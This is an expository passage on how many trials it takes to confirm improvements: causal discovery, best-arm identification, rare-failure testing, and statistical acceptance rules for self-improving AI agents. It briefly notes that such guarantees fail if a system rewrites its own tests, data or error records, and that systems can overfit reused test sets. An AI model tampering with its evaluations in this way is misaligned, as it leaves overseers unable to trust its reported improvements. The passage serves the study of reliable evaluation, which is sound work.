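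Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, count the experiments needed to find every direct causal link among N variables. They assume that the variables have no unmeasured common causes and no feedback, and that each experiment includes enough data to determine exactly which variables are independent. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough when N > 2, and in the worst case all of them are necessary, even if each experiment is chosen using the earlier results. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once, the worst-case minimum falls to log₂ N + 1, rounded down. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

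The saving comes from testing many pairs of variables at once. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes but leaves its effects intact. An experiment that randomises only one variable of a pair shows whether that variable directly causes the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two have a direct link, but not necessarily its direction. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about the link.

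To cover every pair among 1,024 variables, the experimenter can give each variable a different ten-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, at least one of the ten experiments randomises one variable but not the other. An eleventh round, with no intervention, shows which pairs are linked. If the experimenter can randomise at most 16 variables at a time, a similar scheme takes 191 experiments.

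The number of experiments needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that 2 log₂ N experiments are enough for N variables when there are unmeasured common causes, or 20 experiments for 1,024 variables. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) covers a restricted class of models that can contain feedback loops. There, the experimenter needs at least as many interventions as there are variables in the smallest set that includes a member of every loop. In simulations, an adaptive method that was not given the causal graph came close to this minimum.

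Two causal routes can also cancel out, making causally linked variables look independent. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) weakens the faithfulness assumption, which rules this out. Its method limits the size of each intervention but uses on the order of N² interventions.

Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as combinatorial rather than statistical, because the bounds don't count the trials within each experiment. If the machine's vibration matched its temperature only 51% of the time, the engineer would still need only one experiment, but that experiment would take about 13,250 trials instead of seven.

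### What decides the saving

How much it helps to choose experiments depends largely on how much information the learner can get from each answer. A yes-or-no answer provides a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the result is reliable. The engineer's first temperature test provides one bit. The first query on the circle with 1,000 arcs provides only 0.011 bits, because the answer is almost certain to be "yes". If the learner is trying to tell whether a label is "yes" 51% or 49% of the time, each label provides about 0.0003 bits. A passive record of the machine provides no information about whether heat or vibration is the cause.

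A learner that chooses its own experiments needs exponentially fewer labels when it can keep finding questions that split the remaining possibilities fairly evenly and get reliable answers to them. If the useful answers are nearly as random as coin flips, the learner can at most avoid labeling inputs it already understands. This may reduce the number of labels by a large constant factor, or not at all if every input is equally common and equally uncertain.

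Programmers face both situations when they look for a change that damaged a system. Suppose one of 1,000 successive changes made a program crash on a certain input. They can find it in ten runs by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. If the change instead lowered the program's success rate from 60% to 59%, they could still halve the range, but each comparison would take nearly 13,000 runs to keep the chance of error to 5%.

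## How many trials does it take to confirm that a successor is better?

Suppose an AI system now in use, the incumbent, succeeds on 50% of its tasks, and a modified system proposed to replace it, the successor, succeeds on 52%. A tester who knows neither rate wants to identify the better system with at most a 5% chance of error. This is best-arm identification with two arms, where each run of a system gives one success or failure.

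### Two systems

It takes about 3,310 tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads 50% or 52% of the time. Comparing two systems with those success rates takes four times as many runs, because the tester must rule out every pair of rates in which the incumbent is better. In the hardest pair to rule out, both systems succeed about 51% of the time and the incumbent is very slightly ahead. Each rate in that pair is only one percentage point from the true rate, so a run of either system adds 0.0002 on average to the evidence against the pair, compared with 0.0008 for a toss of the coin.

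Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, state the bound for any two success rates. If N is the total number of runs, then

E[N] ≥ d(1 − δ, δ)/d*.

The numerator is 2.65 for δ = 0.05, as it was for the coin. The denominator d* is the KL divergence between either true rate and the intermediate rate that is equally far from both. Here that rate is about 51% and d* is 0.0002, so the tester needs at least about 13,240 runs, or 6,620 of each system.

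Halving the gap between two systems' success rates quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 520 runs, telling 50% from 51% takes about 53,000, and telling 50% from 50.1% takes 5.3 million. Gaps are easier to detect when both systems usually succeed, so telling 90% from 92% takes about 4,330 runs.

The bound applies to a tester who promises at most a 5% chance of error however small the gap is. If she knew that one system succeeds 50% of the time and the other 52%, but not which was which, the minimum would fall to about 3,310 runs. If she already knows from a long record that the incumbent's rate is 50%, she only has to show that the successor's is higher, which takes about 3,310 runs of the successor. But the record must come from the same kind of tasks, or the comparison will be misleading.

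Methods proven to work need more runs than the lower bound. Kaufmann and colleagues analyse a rule that runs both systems equally often and stops when one is far enough ahead. The required lead grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of runs, which guards against stopping on a lucky streak. For success rates of 50% and 52%, this rule would stop after about 50,000 runs, nearly four times the bound. The ratio falls as the tester demands more confidence: with δ = 0.001, the rule would take about 82,000 runs, about 2.4 times the bound of about 34,000.

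If the two systems receive numerical scores and one system's scores vary more, that system should get more of the runs. For normally distributed scores with known standard deviations, Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best split is proportional to those standard deviations. An equal split needs at most twice as many runs as the best split.

### Testing both systems on the same tasks

The figure of 13,240 assumes every run is independent. A tester can often use far fewer runs by giving both systems the same tasks, since a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

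Suppose both systems succeed on 46% of tasks and both fail on 44%. The successor alone succeeds on 6%, and the incumbent alone on 4%. The success rates are still 52% and 50%, but the tester can now ignore the 90% of tasks on which the systems agree. On the rest, the successor wins 60% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from 50%. Averaged over all tasks, each task adds about 0.002 to the evidence, so she needs at least about 1,320 tasks, or 2,640 runs, a fifth of the number needed with independent runs.

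The saving depends on how often the systems disagree. If their results on a task were unrelated, they would disagree on half of all tasks, and the minimum would return to about 13,240 runs. If the successor instead succeeded wherever the incumbent does and also on a further 2% of tasks, about 190 tasks would be enough. A successor that differs from the incumbent by one small change may come close to the second case, unless the systems' outputs are so random that two runs of the same system often disagree.

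### Many candidates

A system searching for improvements may have many possible successors to compare. Kaufmann and colleagues derive a bound for this case by requiring the tester to rule out, for each candidate, the possibility that it is slightly better than the true best. Only runs of that candidate help rule this out, so the tester must run it at least 2.65/KL times when δ = 0.05, where KL is the divergence between its results and those of the best candidate. For success rates near one half, this is about 1.3/Δ², where Δ is the candidate's gap to the best. The total number of runs then grows with the sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates, where Δ for the best candidate is its gap to the runner-up.

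This sum has the right order of magnitude but can be too low by a factor of two, because it ignores worlds in which two candidates change at once. Garivier and Kaufmann find the exact figure, which they call the characteristic time T*. Let w_a be the share of runs that candidate a receives and μ_a its true success rate. Let λ be a world in which a different candidate is best, and λ_a the rate of candidate a in that world. Then

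1/T* = max over w of [min over λ of Σ w_a d(μ_a, λ_a)],

E[N] ≥ T* · d(1 − δ, δ).

The sum is the average evidence per run against the world λ. For each split of the runs, the minimum is the evidence against the world that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum is taken over splits to make that evidence as large as possible. At the best split, the evidence against every challenger grows at the same rate, because otherwise the tester could move some runs from an easy comparison to a harder one.

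In one of their examples, four candidates succeed 50%, 45%, 43% and 40% of the time. The best split gives them 41.7%, 39.0%, 13.6% and 5.7% of the runs. The last candidate gets few runs because it is furthest behind the best candidate and so is easy to rule out. The best candidate usually gets the most because it takes part in every comparison. T* is about 990, so identifying the best candidate at δ = 0.1 takes at least about 1,740 runs.

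Most of the runs are needed to rule out close competitors. Suppose one candidate succeeds 52% of the time and 99 others succeed 50% of the time. Under a normal approximation, the minimum number of runs needed to identify the best candidate at δ = 0.05 is nearly 400,000, about thirty times the number needed for two systems with these success rates. The best candidate would get 9% of the runs and each of the others just under 1%. If the 99 others succeeded only 42% of the time, about 16,000 runs would be enough.

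### Track-and-Stop

The best split depends on the success rates, which the tester does not know. Garivier and Kaufmann's method, Track-and-Stop, estimates them as it goes:

1. After each run, it updates every candidate's estimated success rate and computes the split that would be best if the estimates were correct.
2. It next runs the candidate that is furthest behind its share. Any candidate with fewer than roughly √t runs after t runs in total takes priority, so that a few unlucky early results cannot eliminate a good candidate for ever.
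3. For each challenger, it compares how well the data fit the current ranking with how well they would fit if the challenger were at least as good as the leader. It stops when the evidence against every challenger exceeds a threshold, and names the leader.

For success-or-failure results with k candidates, the threshold log(2t(k − 1)/δ), where t is the number of runs so far, keeps the chance of error below δ. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of runs divided by log(1/δ) approaches T*, the lowest limit any method with this error guarantee can achieve.

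For ordinary values of δ, the threshold is still higher than the lower bound requires. With four candidates and δ = 0.1, the threshold is about 12.4 after 4,000 runs, while the lower bound requires only 1.76. Garivier and Kaufmann report that even a lower threshold, which their theory did not yet cover, was more cautious than necessary in simulations. In 3,000 simulations of the example above, Track-and-Stop needed about 4,050 runs on average, compared with 8,440 and 9,590 for two earlier methods. The lower bound was 1,740.

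When δ stays fixed and the gap Δ shrinks, Garivier and Kaufmann's bound is too low, as Chen and Li (2015) point out in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*. A tester who doesn't know the gap has to keep checking whether she has enough evidence, and each check is another chance to be misled by luck. With two candidates, the worst-case number of runs grows as (1/Δ²) log log(1/Δ) instead of 1/Δ². The extra factor hardly matters in practice, since it rises only from 1.4 to 2.2 as the gap shrinks from two percentage points to a hundredth of a point.

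### When the number of runs is fixed

So far the tester has chosen a confidence level and run the systems until she reached it. She might instead have a fixed budget of T runs and want the lowest chance of error. Theorists understand this second setting much less well, even though it seems symmetric to the first.

With two systems, a tester needs about as many runs whether she fixes the budget in advance or stops once she has enough evidence. For normally distributed scores with known variances, Kaufmann and colleagues prove that both approaches need the same number of runs as δ shrinks. For success-or-failure results, a fixed budget needs fewer. Stopping early saved many runs when the tester knew both possible rates of a coin, but here she doesn't know the gap between the systems, so she must gather enough evidence to justify stopping. With a fixed budget, she doesn't need that justification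 and names the leader when the runs are used up.

With many candidates and a fixed budget, the tester must decide how quickly to discard weak candidates without knowing how hard the problem is. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ² over all candidates except the best. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, prove that for any strategy, some problem with k candidates requires on the order of H log(k) log(1/δ) runs. When the confidence is fixed instead of the budget and δ is small, on the order of H log(1/δ) runs are enough. The extra factor of log k, which is 4.6 for 100 candidates, arises because the tester doesn't know H. A tester with a good estimate of H in advance can avoid it. Successive Rejects, an existing method that discards candidates one after another, achieves the bound up to a constant factor.

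Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, asked whether the fixed-budget setting has a counterpart to T*, meaning a formula for each problem's difficulty that a single method can match on every problem. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, shows that no such formula exists when there are three or more candidates and the results follow a standard type of distribution, such as success or failure. The paper compares every method with an imaginary tester who knows all the success rates, fixes the best split of runs in advance, and names the candidate with the highest average. For any method, there is some problem on which it needs more runs than this tester to reach the same small chance of error, at least 17% more with three candidates and about 3.5 times as many with 100.

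Goldberger's proof uses a family of problems that need different splits of the runs. In one, the tester must spend nearly all her runs on the first two candidates. In each of the others, a different candidate is far ahead of the rest and needs a large share of the runs. A split that suits one problem wastes runs on another, and the tester can't tell in time which problem she faces because they can all produce the same early results.

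With two candidates, the number of trials needed depends on the kind of data. A formula exists for normally distributed scores, but *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) shows that none exists for success-or-failure results. Researchers have not settled what a good method should aim for instead when the number of trials is fixed in advance. One possible standard is the best performance on the hardest problems, but Goldberger notes that the known methods that reach it take too much computation to use. Another is that no other method does better on every problem. For two candidates with success-or-failure results, running both equally often meets this second standard.

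These difficulties have only a limited effect on the number of runs needed. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one that needs at most logarithmic factors more runs. The conversion divides the budget into stages and starts with a very strict confidence level. If the method has not stopped by the end of a stage, it restarts with a looser level. With four stages, the allowed error might be 0.4%, 6%, 25% and then 50%. The first stage to finish gives the answer, so easier problems get more reliable answers.

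For other questions, ignorance can increase the number of runs far more. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a successor falls below some minimum score on any of 50 skills. If she knew which skill to suspect, she could test only that one. Degenne shows that in the worst case no method does better than testing all the skills equally, which takes 50 times as many runs as testing only the suspect skill.

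### Accepting a candidate that is nearly the best

Telling a 50% success rate from a 50.1% success rate takes millions of runs, but few users would care which of the two systems they got. A tester can avoid doing that many runs by accepting any candidate whose success rate is within ε of the best.

To compare two systems with ε set to one percentage point, a tester can run each about 13,500 times and keep whichever does better. If the true gap is one point or more, she picks the worse system at most 5% of the time. If the gap is smaller, either choice is acceptable. These 27,000 runs are enough however close the two systems are, whereas finding the better of 50% and 50.1% takes 5.3 million. With ε at two points, about 6,800 runs in total are enough. This is below the bound of 13,240 for a two-point gap because that bound is for a tester who must also be right about smaller gaps.

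For k candidates, Chen and Li report that (k/ε²) log(1/δ) runs are necessary and sufficient in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Median elimination achieves this bound. In each round, it runs all the remaining candidates equally often, then discards the half with the lowest averages. The number of runs no longer depends on how close the candidates are to one another, only on how many there are and how much precision and confidence the tester wants.

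When one of the candidates is the incumbent, the tolerance allows the tester to replace it with a successor that is worse by up to ε. She has ruled out a loss greater than ε but has not confirmed an improvement.

### Rare failures

Testers may also need to show that a successor is safe, which often means showing that it almost never fails. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that it completes n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. A tester who sees no failures in 3/p runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for one in a million she needs about 3 million.

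She cannot use fewer runs, even if the system is perfect. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, which is the same record a perfect system would produce. Any rule that approves the perfect system on this record must also approve the other that often.

Each failure raises the number of runs the tester needs, to about 4.7/p in total after one failure and about 6.3/p after two. A system whose true failure rate is only a little below the limit therefore takes many runs to approve. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs and the true rate is one in 2,000. To have a 95% chance of approving this system and only a 5% chance of approving one that fails at the limit, the tester needs at least about 17,000 runs.

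Comparing two systems takes even more runs, because neither failure rate is known. If the incumbent fails once in 1,000 runs and the successor once in 2,000, confirming that the successor is safer takes at least about 62,000 independent runs. The successor fails half as often, but the difference is only one failure in every 2,000 runs.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. If the cars really had half the human rate, the comparison would take at least about 1.7 billion miles, or 35 years for the same fleet.

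If the manufacturer changes the driving software during testing, the earlier miles count towards the new version only to the extent that it drives like the old one. Testers can finish sooner by counting more frequent events, such as injury crashes, but they must then assume that a car with fewer of these also has fewer fatal crashes.

### Measuring performance on long tasks

Confirmation also takes a long time when each trial is long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

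In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Running the model more often on the same tasks would not help much. If a suite has five very long tasks, and a model always succeeds at some and always fails at the others, then 40 results from eight runs of each task contain no more information about long tasks in general than five results from one run of each.

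With an interval this wide, a large improvement could go undetected. Suppose METR measured a successor separately and with the same precision. If the interval covers 95% and is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the successor's estimated horizon would have to be nearly four times as long for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In practice the comparison may be more precise, because both models would attempt many of the same tasks and so share part of the error.

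A larger suite narrows the interval, but it takes work to build and run. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the testing software. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals. METR also warns that limited capacity may lead it to delay or skip some measurements of new models. Each new task also adds human work, because METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it. A hundred new tasks of 40 hours each would take people 4,000 hours to complete once.

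## What does it cost to keep confirming improvements, one after another?

A self-improving system has to make a long series of comparisons, and the chance of at least one error grows with each. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a modification that makes no difference to performance. After 20 such modifications, the chance that at least one has passed as an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After 100, it is 99.4%. Harmful changes can pass in the same way, and each accepted change becomes part of the system that proposes the next one.

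### A shrinking error allowance

The tester can instead set one allowance δ for the whole series and give attempt k the share

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)].

Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these shares never add up to more than δ, however long the series runs. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most δ. This holds even when earlier results determine which modification comes next. Rejected candidates use up their shares too, because each could have passed by luck.

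Later attempts need more evidence. Suppose the tester compares success rates of 50% and 52% with independent runs, and wants a 95% chance of accepting a real improvement of that size. A single test with a 5% allowance takes at least about 13,240 runs. With δ = 0.05 for the whole series, the minimum rises as follows:

| Attempt | Error allowance | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 16,500 |
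| 10 | 0.045% | 35,500 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 79,000 |

The number of runs needed grows logarithmically with the number of attempts. The thousandth attempt needs nearly five times as many runs as the first, and halving the gap once raises the requirement by almost as much. A tester who knows there will be exactly 100 attempts can give each an equal share of 0.05%, and then needs at least about 35,000 runs per attempt.

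In an endless series of tests, no fixed error allowance per attempt is small enough to keep the overall chance of a mistake low. If every modification is useless and every test uses fresh data, the chance of never accepting a modification is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…, where αᵢ is the allowance for attempt i. This product stays above 95% only if the allowances sum to at most 0.051.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

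Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for systems whose performance is known only from noisy tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error allowance shared across successive changes.

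Their procedure fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and αₖ before anyone sees the test results. One version of the test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and runs both systems on the same random task. If only the candidate succeeds, she gains a fixed fraction of her money, say a quarter, and if only the incumbent succeeds, she loses the same fraction. She accepts the candidate if her money reaches 1/αₖ. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, her money does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. She may check after every task, because this bound holds whenever she stops. With a quarter staked each time, the first attempt requires 40 units, or at least 17 wins, and the tenth requires 2,200 units, or at least 35 wins.

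With probability at least 1 − δ, every change accepted over the system's lifetime is then a real improvement on the chosen measure. This holds only if the system can't rewrite the tests, the test data or the record of how much allowance it has used. Even then, the system may not find any improvements.

Wu and colleagues tried the procedure on a small numerical problem with known answers. A program estimated 36 integrals, and each modification changed how finely it divided the range of integration. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. When eight quick comparisons were enough to accept a change, in 76.5% of the runs at least one accepted change made the program worse. With confirmation, they observed no false acceptances, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. Confirmation took about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

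The shrinking allowance did not visibly help here, since confirming each change at a constant 5% also produced no false acceptances and needed slightly fewer evaluations. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate integrals, even the quick comparisons produced no errors.

The allowance did matter in a second set of simulations, where many candidates had no effect. It cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were harmless, and it also blocked useful changes. In one setting with small improvements, the system accepted an average of 0.32 good changes per run with the allowance, compared with 1.30 under the constant 5% rule.

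They also ran the procedure on an image classifier with 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three copies of the current model with different learning rates and picked the most promising copy as the candidate. They then compared the candidate with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model was right on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but only it was right on 401 draws and only the current model was right on 405, so the system rejected it.

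Running the models for each confirmation took about 32 seconds, while the training took about four hours. Confirmation is quick when a trial only involves classifying one image and the gain is large. On a further set of images, the rejected model scored 0.04 points above its parent. If that difference were real, confirming it would take at least about two million images.

### Can the improvements continue for ever?

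Wu and colleagues prove that acceptances eventually stop under two conditions. Suppose the test on attempt k accepts a useless candidate with probability at most αₖ, and these limits sum to at most δ over all attempts. Suppose also that no possible set of test results is more than C times as likely with a better candidate as with a useless one. Each test then accepts a better candidate with probability at most Cαₖ, so the expected total number of acceptances is at most Cδ, even if every candidate is a real improvement.

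If each attempt uses at most N win-or-lose comparisons, C is at most 2ᴺ. With ten comparisons per attempt and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 51 acceptances. With 512 comparisons, the limit is a 153-digit number, too large to matter in practice.

A fixed sample size becomes inadequate much sooner than that. Wu and colleagues calculate that, with 512 comparisons and a constant 5% allowance, the best possible test would accept a candidate with a true win rate of 55% in 73% of cases. Under the shrinking allowance, it would accept the same candidate in 15% of cases at the tenth attempt and 4% at the fortieth.

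The tester can keep accepting gains of a given size by collecting more evidence for each new attempt, and the logarithmic growth in the table above is enough. Sharing evidence between attempts is another option, if the tester can show that this remains valid. Starting again with a fresh allowance would also restore the acceptance rate, but would give up the lifetime guarantee.

If the tester instead accepts candidates that may be up to one percentage point worse than the incumbent, ten acceptances in a row could lower performance by ten points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software updates that calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". Comparing each candidate with both the incumbent and an older approved version helps prevent it.

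### Reusing the same test set

Creating new test tasks for every attempt may take a lot of resources, so developers often reuse a fixed set. But the system may then learn the peculiarities of that set.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are random, so no rule can do better than 50% on new questions. A system tries 1,000 random rules and learns each one's score. The best rule would probably score about 51.6% by luck. The system can then reverse every rule that scored below 50% and answer each question by majority vote. Each rule contributes a slight advantage on these questions, so the vote scores about 60%, far more than the best single rule, but the combined rule is still right only half the time on new questions.

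The second strategy is adaptive, because the final rule depends on the earlier scores. With n questions and k tries, picking the best of the original rules inflates the score by order √(log k/n), while combining them inflates it by order √(k/n). An ordinary calculation of the final rule's statistical error doesn't account for this inflation, because it is valid only if the rule was chosen without looking at the test set.

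Wu and colleagues reused a pool of images in their experiment, but drew a new random sample from it for each attempt. They prove that this method validly measures accuracy on the pool itself, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that has adapted to the pool will also do well on other images.

Telling the system less about its results limits the damage from reusing a test set. Suppose it learns only whether each candidate passed, and the tester retires the test set after ten acceptances. Over 1,000 candidates, a test could then follow any of about 3 × 10²³ possible histories of passes and failures. The tester must divide the 5% allowance among all of them, but the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of their number. The test set must therefore be about 13 times as large as for a single test at 5%, whereas 1,000 separate test sets would need thousands of times as many tasks in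 total as that single test. Reuse reduces only the number of tasks needed, since every candidate still has to attempt them.

### When the incumbent is already good

Many current systems improve themselves by changing the harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model) while leaving the model unchanged. A change that fixes one kind of failure may break something that used to work. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to accept such changes safely.

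Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the amount by which a candidate's results on failed tasks raise the overall score, and D the average size of its changes, up or down, on tasks that previously went well. In the worst case all those changes are losses, so the overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z)D.

With L at six percentage points, D at five and an incumbent that fails 30% of the time, the candidate is at least 2.5 points better. Cai and colleagues accept a candidate only if this figure stays positive after allowing for measurement error. They call the rule "Two-Gate", but it differs from Wang and colleagues' Two-Gate rule, which limits the capacity of a self-modifying learner. If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most β, the total improvement over the series is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains, with probability at least 1 − β.

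The rule cannot confirm further improvements once the incumbent is good enough. Suppose each task counts as a success or a failure, the rule allows an average change of five points on previously successful tasks, and measurement error subtracts another two. Once the incumbent succeeds on about 93% of tasks, even perfect performance on the rest would not make up for the assumed losses. Cai and colleagues show that a second rule, which measures each candidate's actual losses, can confirm improvements above this level.

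No rule can avoid needing more runs to confirm smaller gains. Let u be the gap between the incumbent's average score and a perfect one, and consider candidates that would close half of it. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any reliable procedure needs at least Z/(10u) runs of the candidate on average, provided u is at most Z/2. With Z at 30% and u at a tenth of a percentage point, this is only 30 runs, so the bound is more useful for showing how the required number of runs grows than how large it is. Their method uses on the order of 1/u² tasks and runs each on the order of 1/u² times.

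The earlier figures for rare failures grow at the same rate as the bound. Confirming a fall in the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes at least about 62,000 runs, and confirming the next halving takes about 124,000.

In an experiment on data-science programming problems, a lack of evidence limited the number of confirmed improvements far more than a lack of good ideas did. Cai and colleagues generated 288 candidate modifications and tested them on 48 tasks per setting, but only two passed. When they ran the candidates repeatedly on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the system had generated them. Those shares are uncertain, but for one rejected candidate the extra runs supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points on the other tasks.

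### Attempts to save evaluations

Testing is especially expensive for coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports figures for agents that modify their own code. In one configuration, producing a modification cost $0.12, while testing it on 50 programming exercises cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours of processor time. Developers have therefore looked for ways to test less.

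**Testing the promising variants more often.** The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps many variants of an agent and uses Thompson sampling to decide which to test next (described in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For each variant, it draws a random success rate consistent with the variant's results so far, then tests the variant with the highest draw on one more task. If one variant has passed eight of ten tasks and another two of ten, the weaker one gets the higher draw about once in 200 times. To decide which variant to modify next, the machine pools each variant's results with those of all its descendants.

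The method does not test all variants on the same tasks, and Fu and colleagues found that variants which happened to receive easier tasks often looked better than they were. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the final agent solved 30.5%, a large gain over the initial agent's 20.0%. An agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an older method that tests variants on fixed sets of tasks, solved 27.1%, only about eight exercises fewer than the final agent.

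Liu and colleagues use the same sampling method but learn more from each test. Their system compares an agent's failures across tasks, or two agents' records on the same task, before it proposes a change. They report that this raised one model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%.

**Choosing tests for each change.** In the earlier example where two systems agreed on 90% of tasks, the tester needed at least about 1,320 tasks. If she could predict which tasks they would disagree on, she could test only those and would need about 130. She would then have no check on whether the change causes harm on other tasks.

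In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose tasks related to each change and others that might reveal damage. A promising change must then pass a second round of testing, mostly on different tasks. Their budget was 200 units, counting both task runs and other model sessions, while three rival methods could use 300 to 4,800 task runs. Average success on held-out tasks rose by 3.1 to 5.7 percentage points across three harnesses, and no harness ended below its starting score on any of four benchmarks. When they replaced the chosen tasks with fixed or random ones, the gains disappeared on all three benchmarks they tried.

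This method gives up the statistical guarantee. A batch may contain as few as five tasks with two runs of each, far too few to establish a gain of a few points. The decision depends largely on a model's interpretation of what the agent did and why.

Fu and colleagues ask a language model to compare the code of two variants and say which is better. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44. They use the resulting rankings to help decide which variants to develop further and which to test first. On Polyglot, the rank correlation between the model's scores and the variants' measured success was 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

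The judge proved most useful on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The variant with the best test score during the search had solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the initial agent. In three repeated tests on all 89 tasks, it solved an average of 25.0, while the initial agent solved 26.0. The variant the judge selected had solved only 18 tasks during the search but averaged 32.7 in the repeated tests. The judge had detected that the top-scoring variant's main new feature was switched off by default.

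A judge that reads code collects no new outcomes from the world, so it can contribute only information it already has or can infer. Fu and colleagues used judges stronger than the models that did the coding. A weaker judge ranked the whole set of variants about as well as a stronger one, but it ordered its own top five no better than chance. This comparison used one search per judge, and Fu and colleagues still rely on benchmark tests to validate the final agent.

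**Searching without task evaluation.** In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) let an agent rewrite itself for ten generations using only records of its earlier rewriting. One agent that had trouble reading long records built itself a search tool and later used it on ordinary programming tasks. They ran two lines of descent with each of two model families and tested the final agents on three benchmarks. For both model families, the two lines' average score rose on all three benchmarks, by as much as 7.3 percentage points. One line did not improve on one benchmark, and another solved one fewer task out of 60.

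The searches cost $6.52 and $4.03, compared with $7.53 to $12.35 for methods that tested each candidate, and the final results were similar. But those methods used only ten test tasks. At a success rate of 80%, a score from ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the scores provided little reliable guidance.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) have an agent try several changes separately, compare the resulting programs, and combine the parts that work together. On 60 software-engineering tasks, success rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks confirming that each new program runs and has the required parts. These checks provide limited outside evidence, since whether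 a program runs does not depend on the agent's own assessment.

These searches leave the tester with a single comparison at the end, which can take far fewer runs than confirming each small gain separately. Suppose ten modifications each raise the success rate by one percentage point, from 50% to 60%. Confirming them one at a time takes about half a million runs, even without a shrinking allowance. Confirming only the final version against the original takes about 520. Testing once after m equal gains, instead of after each one, reduces the total runs by a factor of about m³.

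The saving depends on the unconfirmed changes being good on average. If five of the ten raise the success rate by a point and five lower it by a point, there is no overall gain to confirm. If eight raise it and two lower it, the final version will probably pass, but the tester won't know which two to remove.

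## How much dearer is exploring an unknown world than querying a simulator?

In many tasks, a learner must reach a situation before it can gather data about it. A robot, for example, can't find out how a door handle turns until it gets to the door. Markov decision processes (MDPs) describe such tasks, and a learner can gather data from an MDP in two main ways. With simulator access, the learner picks any state and action and receives a sample of the next state. In online exploration, every episode begins at a state the learner doesn't choose, and it sees only the states its own actions lead to.

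### A combination lock

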